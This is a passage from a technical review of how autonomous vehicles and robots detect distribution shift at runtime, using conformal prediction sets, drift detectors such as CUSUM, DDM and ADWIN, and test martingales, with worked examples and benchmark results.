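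Other researchers apply the idea to robot movements. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) builds prediction sets for a vision-language model that checks and steers a robot's actions. *INSIGHT* (2025) tests conformal help triggers on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into motion. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets its threshold by running complete tasks and counting failures, because one uncertain movement can affect the rest of the task.

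### Do unfamiliar inputs widen the set?

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, give the most direct evidence. They calibrated image and shape classifiers and then added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. The shapes come from ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional objects in 40 categories, which stands in for laser-scanner (LiDAR) data. Five of the twelve combinations are shown here, each from the mildest level to the most severe:

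| Data and condition | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, rain | 1.22 → 2.30 | 92% → 75% |
| Shapes, fog | 1.24 → 2.12 | 92% → 70% |
| Shapes, snow | 1.20 → 1.50 | 92% → 88% |
| Small photographs, motion blur | 2.80 → 5.80 | 92% → 77% |
| Larger photographs, fog | 9.50 → 15.17 | 90% → 91% |

The average prediction set grew in all twelve combinations, so a rise in average size over many images is a reasonable sign that conditions have changed. But the sets did not grow enough to maintain coverage, which fell in eleven of the twelve. The paper's abstract gives LiDAR coverage as above 84.5%, which is inconsistent with the 70% and 75% in its detailed results.

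Set size is less reliable as an alarm for a single image. In severe fog, 30% of the sets lacked the correct category, although the average set contained only about two categories. An alarm triggered by sets with more than one category would miss every wrong set with only one, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of those there were. They add a second threshold, based on the classifier's confidence, to decide when the system declines to answer. The share of inputs it declined rose from 13.5% to 63.4% as conditions worsened. They chose this threshold to balance correct and false alarms on the calibration data, and it has no coverage guarantee.

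Sets can also shrink in a new environment. Wang and colleagues moved their robot planner from a world of keys, balls, boxes and doors to one of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without changing the threshold. The model with ordinary training asked for help at 11.7% of steps, down from 12.7%, while the share of missions without a correct plan rose from 1.3% to 4.9%. Their specially trained model asked at 6% of steps, and its failures rose from 1.3% to 1.9%. Coverage stayed above the 95% target for both, perhaps because the new grid was smaller and the missions easier. The test had only 80 missions, but the help rate did not indicate that the objects were new.

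A prediction set can be both small and wrong. Suppose a classifier has only three categories, "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and its prediction set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.2. The three probabilities must add up to 1 for any image. If the classifier assigns 0.97 to "pedestrian" for an image of a horse, the set contains only "pedestrian". The coverage guarantee does not apply, because the calibration images contained no horses and the new image is not exchangeable with them.

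### Predicting whether a safety rule will hold

Like an anomaly score, the size of a prediction set indicates little about danger, because it does not depend on where the set lies. Predictive monitoring therefore calculates a prediction set for the safety margin. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time, such as "stay at least 2 metres from every pedestrian for the next five seconds". The rule's robustness measures how far the system is from breaking it. In this example, robustness is the smallest distance to any pedestrian during the five seconds, minus 2 metres, and a negative value means that the car breaks the rule. The monitor predicts an interval for the robustness and can raise an alarm when the lower end falls below zero.

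*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of such monitors. In its example, a car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and only going straight on breaks the rule. A single interval has to span all three outcomes, so it includes negative values even if the car is about to turn.

Average coverage can also hide a manoeuvre that the monitor predicts badly. Suppose that at another junction 92% of cars go straight on and 8% turn left. If the intervals contain the true value in 97% of the straight crossings but only 10% of the left turns, overall coverage is still 90%. Cairoli and colleagues therefore use a learned model to generate possible futures, sort them by manoeuvre and calibrate each group separately. This gives narrower intervals and a guarantee for each manoeuvre. But every manoeuvre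 needs its own calibration data, which will be scarcest for the rare ones.

A camera-based monitor also has to estimate distances from images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) also wanted to change the rules without recalibrating. Their network estimates the robustness of each rule in a fixed list of simple rules about the recent past. A combined rule takes the smallest of these values for "and" and the largest for "or". If every simple estimate is accurate to within 0.5 metres, every combination is too, so one calibration covers all rules built from the list. Coverage held on recorded drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company.

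### Correcting for a shift of known size

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by weighting each calibration case by a density ratio, which is how common its input is in operation divided by how common it was in calibration. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images show rain, but half of the images in operation will. Each rainy image then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the two groups have equal total weight. A new rainy image also has a weight of 5, so its 95% prediction set has to use the largest of the 100 calibration errors as its threshold.

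If the calibration images contain no rain, the ratio is infinite, and only a set of all possible answers has the required coverage. That set would be a suitable warning, but the system could produce it only if it had already detected the rain. For camera images, engineers would usually have to estimate the ratio with another learned model, and an error in that estimate weakens the guarantee. Weights that depend only on the input also cannot correct for a concept shift, such as a camera knocked out of alignment.

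Robust conformal prediction needs an upper bound on how far the distribution of scores can move. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 5 percentage points, a set calibrated for 95% coverage still has at least 90% coverage after the shift. If it could be 10 points, a 90% guarantee would require calibration for 100%, so the set would have to include every possible outcome.

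Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the shift cannot be determined without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few recordings made under the new conditions or from similar conditions met earlier. Their planner measures how fast nearby road users are moving sideways, generates artificial prediction errors to match, and adds a robust margin because the generator is imperfect.

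They tested it in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The obstacles kept to their lanes in the original calibration data but drifted across lanes in ten test environments. A planner that followed Lindemann and colleagues and used the original calibration often violated the safety distance if it planned only once, at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions, even where coverage had fallen, because the vehicle could react to the obstacles' movements. The robust versions met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments and were almost always safe. However, each planning step took up to half a second, longer than the simulated vehicle's time step of an eighth of a second.

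Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, gives collision figures for simulated road traffic. The simulation started from 100 recorded scenes, changed the speed of other cars by up to 20% and added new cars every four seconds. The planners had a coverage target of 80%:

| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Time steps in collision or off the road |
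|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal regions | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
| Robust regions for flagged cars only | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Worst-case regions for all cars | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

The planner with the highest coverage had the worst failure rate. Its large prediction regions often left no free path between the cars on either side, and it drove off the road. All three failure rates are far too high for real traffic, so the comparison between them matters more than the values.

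The second planner in the table enlarges the region around a car only if the car's latest movement fell outside an earlier prediction. This check also acts as a weak alarm. It flagged 21% of cases in unaltered traffic, close to the 20% expected with an 80% target, and 31% in altered traffic.

### Widening the set after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses observed misses to adjust the size of the next set. It needs neither a density ratio nor a bound on the shift. After each prediction, it updates the permitted miss rate α_t:

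α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ controls how quickly the method reacts, and err_t is 1 if the truth lay outside the set and 0 otherwise.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and each correct set raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. No set can have a negative miss rate, so the method returns the set of all possible answers. A planner cannot avoid every possible position, so this set can trigger the fallback. But it also never misses, so α_t rises at each step and is positive again after eight steps, even if the cause of the misses is still there.

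The method has a long-run guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, including data that drift. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses in the first T steps is αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. In the example, α_t cannot fall below −0.045, so there are at most 0.1T + 2.9 misses. Over 1,000 steps, the miss rate is therefore at most 10.3%.

This guarantee covers only the average over time. The first three sets may all be wrong while a pedestrian steps into the road. A long stretch of easy predictions makes a later burst of misses worse. If pedestrians stand still and 80 sets in a row are correct, α_t rises to 0.5, and the set then contains everything only after 12 consecutive misses. Dixit and colleagues applied adaptive conformal prediction to motion planning in 2023. Rahaman and colleagues object to this line of work because an average over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

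The method can also raise frequent false alarms. Suppose that nothing has changed, misses are independent and each set misses exactly as often as α_t permits. With the values above, chance misses would still push α_t to zero or below about once every 260 predictions, which at ten predictions per second means a needless fallback about every 26 seconds. Reducing γ to 0.005 would make these false alarms extremely rare, but α_t would then take 23 misses in a row, instead of three, to fall from 0.1 to below zero.

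Each update also has to wait until the true outcome is known. If a planner predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, it can count a miss only after those two seconds. At ten predictions per second, it can count a third consecutive miss only 2.2 seconds after making the first wrong prediction. A car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres in that time. For other outputs, the true answer may never become available. For example, a car that labels a horse "pedestrian" and drives past it may never receive the correct label.

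## How do error-rate and window-based drift detectors work, and how well?

A drift detector reads a stream of numbers, usually a model's errors, and raises an alarm when the recent numbers differ from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Adaptive conformal inference also responds to errors, but it adjusts the next prediction set instead of raising an alarm. Among the classic drift detectors, CUSUM adds up small deviations, DDM puts a control limit on the error rate, and ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window. All three normally require knowing when the model was wrong, and in a vehicle this information often arrives late or never.

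### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from industrial quality control, where E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. It needs a distribution f for the data under normal conditions and a distribution g for the data after a change. With each observation x_t it updates a sum

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(g(x_t)/f(x_t)))

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. An observation that is more likely under g raises the sum, and one that is more likely under f lowers it. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm.

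Suppose a car's predictions of where other cars will go are off by 4 metres on average before a change and 5 metres after it, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both cases. If the errors are normally distributed, the logarithm is x_t − 4.5. Errors of 5.2, 4.1 and 5.6 metres then take the sum from 0 to 0.7, then 0.3, then 1.4. After the change, the sum grows by 0.5 per observation on average, so it reaches a threshold of 7 in about 14 observations.

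The threshold also limits false alarms. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard result that a threshold of b keeps the mean time to a false alarm at or above e^b observations. For b = 7, this minimum is about 1,100 observations, or less than two minutes at ten per second. Doubling b to 14 raises the minimum to 1.2 million observations, or 33 hours, but only doubles the detection delay, to 28 observations. This favourable trade-off requires independent errors and a correct f.

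Engineers seldom know g in advance. One version that Guo and colleagues tested instead assumes that a change adds a fixed amount κ to the errors. When the errors rose by 2.5, the detector worked with κ = 1 but failed with κ = 5 and κ = 10. With normally distributed errors, the sum tends to grow only if the real shift is more than half of κ, so a shift of 2.5 is too small when κ is 5 or more. Setting κ to the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer.

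The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that needs neither distribution:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − x̄_t − δ)

Here x̄_t is the mean of all observations so far and δ is a tolerance. With a mean of 4 metres and a tolerance of 0.5, the detector adds x_t − 4.5, as CUSUM does in the example. A slow drift also raises x̄_t, which hides part of the change.

### A control limit on the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, treats a classifier's mistakes like defective items from a production line. After t predictions with an error rate of p_t, the standard deviation of that rate is

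s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_t and s_t at the step where their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_t + s_t exceeds p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when it exceeds p_min + 3s_min.

After 1,000 predictions with 5% errors, the standard deviation of the error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. If this is the lowest point so far, the warning level is about 6.4% and the drift level is about 7.1%.

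Because p_t averages over the whole history, DDM reacts more slowly the longer it has been running. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 predictions, DDM typically declares drift about 100 predictions later. If the same jump comes after 10,000 predictions, DDM takes about 300 more to declare drift, even though the drift level has fallen to 5.7%.

DDM has no proven limit on false alarms. After every prediction, it compares the current error rate with the lowest rate so far, which may have been low by chance. EDDM, a variant, tracks the number of predictions between consecutive errors. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, recommend EDDM over DDM for moderately gradual changes, but not for sudden ones, and warn that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

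### A window that drops its older part

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and adjusts its length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users need not guess how quickly their data will change. At each step, ADWIN tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁. If the means of the two parts differ by more than

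ε = √(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it reports a change and discards the older part. For independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ per step. If the true means differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shortens the window with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

These guarantees slow detection. If the error rate makes the same jump from 5% to 20% after 1,000 predictions and δ is 0.002, the newer part needs about 500 predictions before the 15-point difference exceeds ε. A version that uses the observed variance of the errors needs about half as many, which is still more than DDM's 100.

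The guarantee is also weak over long runs, because it bounds the chance of a false alarm only at each step. At ten predictions per second, a bound of 0.002 per step would allow a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, although the actual rate is usually much lower. A test martingale instead bounds the chance of a false alarm over an entire run.

### When nobody supplies the right answer

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which humans and AI share control, notes that classical drift detection assumes a continuous stream of correct answers. It adds that such detectors report a change without locating it, so an engineer cannot tell from an alarm whether the perception, the planning or the actuators have drifted. In banking, the correct answers arrive days or months late, a delay that *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the blind period. A vehicle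 may never get the correct answer, as with the car that mistook a horse for a pedestrian. These detectors are better suited to monitoring predictions of other road users' paths, because the car sees within seconds where those users went.

Without correct answers, engineers have to monitor something else, such as the distribution of the inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. Khan and Sadaoui note that such methods find changes that have not yet affected accuracy, but are more prone to false alarms. These methods also miss any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the one caused by the taxiing aircraft's knocked camera.

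Solozobov tested this limit by adding artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 payment transactions and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the covariate shifts every time but did not detect concept shifts that left the distribution of inputs unchanged. A better statistic would not detect these shifts either, because without labels there is no change to measure.

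Another substitute is the distribution of the model's outputs. If braking situations rise from a tenth of a sign reader's reports to half, something has probably changed. But if it begins to read "30" as "60" and "60" as "30" equally often, the mix of outputs stays the same and the detector misses the errors. False alarms are also likely, since a car that drives past a stadium after a match will correctly report more pedestrians than usual.

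Engineers can also compare two models or two sensors. *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2025) used one network to find and classify road signs in simulated images and another to classify the signs the first had cropped. If the networks disagree, the system enters a safe state and stays there until it receives a reset signal.

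On 600 images with changed lighting, distorted signs or added noise, the sign finder made 112 errors and the other network made 29. Disagreement between the two networks revealed 105 of the sign finder's errors and raised 15 false alarms. Of the seven errors it missed, two were on images that both networks got wrong, and the other five are unexplained.

That is a low miss rate, but the comparison can't catch a sign that the sign finder overlooks completely. The other network then has nothing to classify, and the system moves on to the next image without an alarm. The networks were also trained on the same images, so they may share weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues did not test the combined system on ordinary images, where the two networks had error rates of 1.0% and 0.6%. They would therefore disagree on at most 1.6% of those images, which could still put the car into its safe state about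 once every 60 signs.

### A benchmark of 14 detectors

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real data streams. The streams include electricity prices, forest types and gas-sensor readings, but none comes from a robot. The closest to vehicle data is a stream of smartphone accelerometer readings used to classify road surfaces.

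Nobody knows exactly when a real stream drifted. The researchers therefore shuffled each stream to remove any existing drift and inserted one artificial change at a random point between 50% and 80% of its length. They ran 50 trials for each combination of stream and drift type. The four types were:

- **Feature filtering**, which drops observations in which one input is above its median. This is a covariate shift.
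- **Feature permutation**, which reorders the inputs, as if someone had plugged the sensors into the wrong sockets.
- **Class prior drift**, which makes one category rarer.
- **Label swap**, which relabels one category as another. This is a concept shift.

Changes were either abrupt or gradual, and gradual ones took 500 to 2,500 observations to complete. An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and within a set number of observations after it was complete. This limit ranged from 500 to 2,500, depending on the stream.

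Recall is the share of changes that a detector catches in time, so a recall of 58% means a miss rate of 42%. The benchmark can slightly overstate recall because it counts several correct alarms for one change separately. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per fixed number of observations. Delay is the time to the alarm as a fraction of the permitted time, and it excludes missed changes.

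The table lists the three detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues rate best overall, followed by common older methods. SEED and STEPD compare recent errors with earlier ones. ABCD is a detector for high-dimensional data, applied here to the error rate. GMA tracks a moving average that gives recent errors more weight.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt covariate shift | Recall, abrupt concept shift | Recall, gradual concept shift | Precision, gradual concept shift |
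|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 29% | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 36% | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ABCD | 14% | 37% | 28% | 17% |
| ADWIN | 40% | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| DDM | 23% | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| CUSUM | 23% | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| Page-Hinkley | 2% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| GMA | 97% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

Even SEED and STEPD missed about four in ten abrupt concept shifts, and on gradual ones they raised more than three false alarms for every correct one. GMA caught nearly every shift because it raised alarms constantly. DDM probably had high recall on gradual shifts for the same reason, since its precision was 6%. Shifts made by permuting features were much easier to detect, and SEED and STEPD caught over 90% of the abrupt ones. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) wrote that existing detectors had few misses but many false alarms. In the benchmark, detectors also raised many false alarms, but they missed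 many shifts too.

Cerqueira and colleagues report false alarm rates and delays only as rankings. Among the accurate detectors, ABCD ranked best on false alarms, while SEED and STEPD were near the middle. An alarm counted as a success if it came within the deadline, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 observations, or 50 seconds to about four minutes at ten observations per second.

The benchmark also included two detectors that work without labels. A version of ABCD that monitors the inputs caught 96% of abrupt feature permutations but no label swaps. It caught only 1% of the feature-filtering changes, even though these affect the inputs directly. STUDD, which trains a second model to imitate the first and tracks how well it succeeds, had a recall of 41% on abrupt label swaps. STUDD could probably detect these swaps because the benchmark's classifier kept learning from the new labels, which changed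 its outputs. A vehicle's model usually stays fixed between updates, so label swaps would not change its outputs.

Other features of the benchmark also limit how well its results apply to vehicles. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring observations that tends to cause false alarms on a real drive. The detectors received every label immediately. On the other hand, a classifier that keeps learning recovers from the change and so erases some of the evidence of drift, whereas a fixed model keeps making mistakes.

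The scores also depend heavily on the classifier. For label swaps in the electricity data, Page-Hinkley had an F1 score of 0.02 with one classifier and 0.78 with another. Cerqueira and colleagues suspect a fundamental weakness in the method, which is hard to reconcile with the higher score.

### From seconds to minutes in vehicles

CUSUM looks much better on vehicle data when engineers can model the errors well. Guo and colleagues slightly altered the recorded movements of other cars, which raised one model's average prediction error on an urban dataset from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. They set all detectors to the same average time before a false alarm. CUSUM detected the change after 3 samples on average when given the full distributions of the errors before and after the change, and after 8 when given only their means and variances. A test against a moving average took 15 samples and a chi-square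 test took 50.

These delays are measured from the first bad prediction and exclude the wait for its outcome. Each prediction covered six frames, so a delay of 3 samples is about 9 with that wait included. The researchers also chose the alterations to cause large errors, and a milder change would take longer to detect.

When a car leaves a busy city centre for the motorway, its prediction errors go from large to small without any drift. Guo and Su (*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) therefore estimate whether the car is in a low-error or a high-error mode and use a separate threshold for each. In simulated streams where modes tended to persist, this cut the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. The mean time to a false alarm rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps, which is still less than four minutes at ten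 steps per second.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a later method that also accounts for how errors follow one another, by comparing blocks of consecutive error pairs with those from normal driving. With thresholds that caught 95% of the OOD cases, the method wrongly flagged 24% of nominal cases on motorways and 39% in dense, unstructured city traffic. Standard CUSUM wrongly flagged 44% and 61%. These false-alarm rates might be acceptable in a monitor that makes a car drive more cautiously, but they are far too high for one that stops the car.

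Drift detectors can also monitor the software a vehicle relies on. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied a valet-parking system in which four small driverless vehicles relied on seven server programs. The monitor read the programs' processor and memory use, not camera images. It raised an alarm only when three tests agreed: Page-Hinkley, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and a check for unusual combinations of values.

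The researchers then installed a real software update, and the alarm came about 600 seconds later. The delay was partly deliberate, because waiting for all three tests should reduce false alarms. Weiß and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and the study covers only this one change. Before the update, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was already 0.1475, just under its threshold of 0.15. The plotted record contains only 33 minutes of normal operation, so even if no alarm sounded in that time, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as five per hour.

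Ten minutes is fast enough for maintenance. The update had lowered the F1 score of the system's separate anomaly detection from 0.69 to 0.52, and retraining raised it to 0.65. An operator could also withdraw the update or keep other vehicles from installing it. But a car at 50 km/h covers more than 8 kilometres in ten minutes, so this alarm comes too late to trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

CUSUM on prediction errors detects drift fast enough to slow a car down during a drive. At ten samples per second, a delay of 14 samples is 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. If predictions are made two seconds ahead, waiting for their outcomes adds 28 metres. This delay may be acceptable when rain gradually makes predictions worse, but it is too long when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead.

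## How can evidence of drift be accumulated with a bound on false alarms?

Unlike ADWIN, a test martingale limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run of any length. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow unless the data have changed. Statisticians usually explain it as the wealth of a gambler who repeatedly bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

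### Fair bets against "nothing has changed"

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair as long as nothing changes. Without a change, no strategy can raise the expected wealth, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

With conformal p-values, a detector can set fair odds without knowing the distribution of the data. In the version that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, the detector ranks each new score among all the scores so far and breaks ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bet is then fair if it multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages 1 over that range.

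*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. Twelve p-values below 0.5 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to about 130.

Another bet, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, multiplies the wealth by εp^(ε−1), so it responds more strongly to very small p-values. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Cai and Koutsoukos's emergency-braking monitor combines the p-values from a short window with the same formula, averaged over ε.

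By Ville's inequality (1939), if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches C is at most 1/C. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches C. Because the bets are fair, the average wealth over many such games is at most 1. If a share q of the games reach C, they contribute at least qC to that average, so q cannot exceed 1/C. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% over the detector's entire life.

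### A bound for all time or a bound on average

Some detectors instead guarantee a lower bound on the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations before a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that no detector can have both a finite ARL and a probability below 1 of ever raising a false alarm. If there is some chance that a detector never raises one, its ARL is infinite.

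Suppose a fleet of aircraft makes 200 taxi runs a day and each run counts as one observation. A detector with an ARL of 20,000 then goes 100 days on average before a false alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but an operator who would ground the fleet will probably prefer the 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. That limit covers the detector only until it is restarted, and each restart after an alarm adds another 1%.

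An average can also hide early false alarms. A detector that raises a false alarm at once in half of all cases, and after 40,000 observations in the other half, has an ARL of about 20,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out for their own detectors by proving that, with a guaranteed ARL of γ, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For γ = 20,000, the probability of a false alarm on the first day of the example is at most 1%.

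### Guessing which episode is newer

Ranking scores works less well for camera images, because a single number may not capture what is changing. Luo and colleagues therefore bet on the predictions of a classifier that is given two images, one from a new episode and one from an old episode that the engineers held back, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, either image is equally likely to be the newer one, so the classifier has a 50% chance of being right, however it was trained.

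After n guesses, of which S were right, the evidence is

M_n = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

Each right guess multiplies the evidence by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These two factors average 1, so the bet is fair. Reaching a threshold of 100 takes at least 13 right guesses in a row, or 14 out of 15. The evidence tends to grow only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time, so a slight shift that lets the classifier be right 60% of the time may never cause an alarm.

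After each guess, the new image joins the classifier's training data as a recent example, so the classifier can learn to recognise a change that nobody anticipated. Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

Luo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 simulated taxi runs, using one random image from each. The old episodes came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones from the evening, in order of time. They compared it with two conformal martingales, one that measures distances between raw images and one that measures distances between features from a pretrained network. All three used a threshold of 100. The results for 100 trials were as follows:

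| Detector | Average time to alarm | Trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 episodes | 0 |
| Conformal martingale, network features | 37.44 episodes | 1 |
| Conformal martingale, raw images | 161.18 episodes | 34 |

Recency prediction detected drift up to 11 times as fast as the raw-image method, which is the paper's headline figure, and 2.6 times as fast as the method with network features. Since no alarm is possible before the 13th episode, the classifier must have been right almost every time.

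In a second simulation, the aircraft's camera is askew. Each image may still look ordinary, but across many episodes the runway tends to appear in a different part of the picture. The recency detector raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after 21.8 episodes on average.

In 300 trials without any shift, the detector raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%. This is consistent with the 1% bound, but 300 trials are too few to confirm it, since a true rate of 2% could produce the same result.

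The hardware test used a free-flyer, a robot that glides almost without friction on a granite table to imitate a docking spacecraft. After each episode, the researchers stuck another white strip over the docking target to simulate paint chipping off with repeated dockings. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. With only one sequence, the test shows that an early warning is possible but not how often one would come.

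A detector that needs 13 episodes cannot stop the first aircraft that meets heavy rain, and Luo and colleagues do not intend theirs to "trigger safety interventions within an episode". A large fleet gathers evidence faster because each vehicle supplies its own episodes. If 50 aircraft taxi in the same new conditions, the evidence could reach the threshold within one round of runs, provided the conditions do not make them all fail at once.

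### Why a long quiet period delays the alarm

In these tests, conditions began to change as soon as monitoring started. A real fleet may operate normally for months first, and during that time a test martingale usually shrinks towards zero, because one right and one wrong guess together multiply its value by 1.46 × 0.54, or about 0.79. Fair bets keep its average across streams at 1, but a few lucky streams account for most of that average.

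After 1,000 nominal episodes, the recency detector's evidence would typically be around e^−120. It would then need about 330 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, instead of 13. The detection times in the table therefore apply only to a change that comes early.

In 2017, Volkhonskiy and colleagues adapted CUSUM so that losses during quiet periods would not delay later detection. They track the logarithm of the wealth and reset it to zero whenever it becomes negative. They acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantee, because each reset restores wealth the gambler has lost. Vovk later proved that a weaker guarantee remains. The rule is equivalent to raising an alarm when the wealth reaches γ times its lowest earlier value, and its average run length (ARL) is at least γ.

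Dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers keeps the stronger guarantee. Each gambler starts betting at a different time and holds cash until then. The shares add up to 1 and every bet is fair, so Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth. When a change occurs, the next gambler to start has no earlier losses and only has to make up for a small initial share.

The difference is large even with the simple 1.5 or 0.5 bet. If a change comes after 1,000 nominal observations and 90% of the p-values are below 0.5 from then on, a gambler who has been betting from the start needs about 500 more observations to reach 100. With the shares that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, the gambler who starts right after the change begins with about 0.00002 and reaches 100 after about 52 observations.

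The same construction can provide either guarantee. If the gamblers' shares add up to 1, it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If each gambler instead starts with a full unit of new money, the total grows by 1 per observation on average even without a change, so the construction bounds only the average run length (ARL).

Another remedy, mixing, helps when the form of the change is unknown. It divides the wealth among several kinds of bet, such as one on small p-values and one on large ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that mixing alone does not solve the problem of late changes. In their example, the delay of a mixture still grows at least in proportion to the length of the quiet period, T, because the bets that could detect the change lose wealth until it happens.

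With restarts, and with bets that the detector learns from recent p-values, they prove that the delay grows only as

ln T / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation that an ideal detector that knew both distributions would gain. In the earlier CUSUM example, where prediction errors rise from 4 to 5 metres, D is 0.5. The formula gives a delay of about 14 observations for a change after 1,000 nominal ones and 28 for a change after a million. Actual delays will be longer, because the formula is a limit for large T and omits the extra observations needed to reach the threshold. For detectors with a guaranteed ARL of γ, the delay is ln γ / D. In both cases, it has been proved that no detector with the same false alarm guarantee can do better in this limit.

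They also prove that if the number of observations before the change is fixed, no detector can both limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm and be certain to detect every possible change. For example, a stream with ten nominal observations followed by a million new ones looks almost the same as one that never changed. Engineers can reduce this problem by placing recorded nominal episodes at the start of the stream.

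Their simulations show both effects. The data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1.2. The limit on ever raising a false alarm is 5%. A change counts as detected if the alarm comes within five times the length of the quiet period:

| Observations before the change | Detected without restarts | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
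|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | over 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of restarting. Both detectors use an aggressive bet that typically cuts the wealth by about two thirds at each nominal observation, so without restarts the wealth falls faster than it would with a gentler bet. The restarted detector also uses a fixed bet in this test, while the theorems' guarantees of the shortest delays apply to learned bets.

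In 1,000 streams of 2,000 nominal observations each, with the same 5% limit, the restarted detector raised a false alarm in 0.1% of the streams and the other in 0.3%. The limit applies to the chance of a false alarm over an endless stream, so a rate below 5% is expected over 2,000 observations.

### Comparing with a fixed reference set

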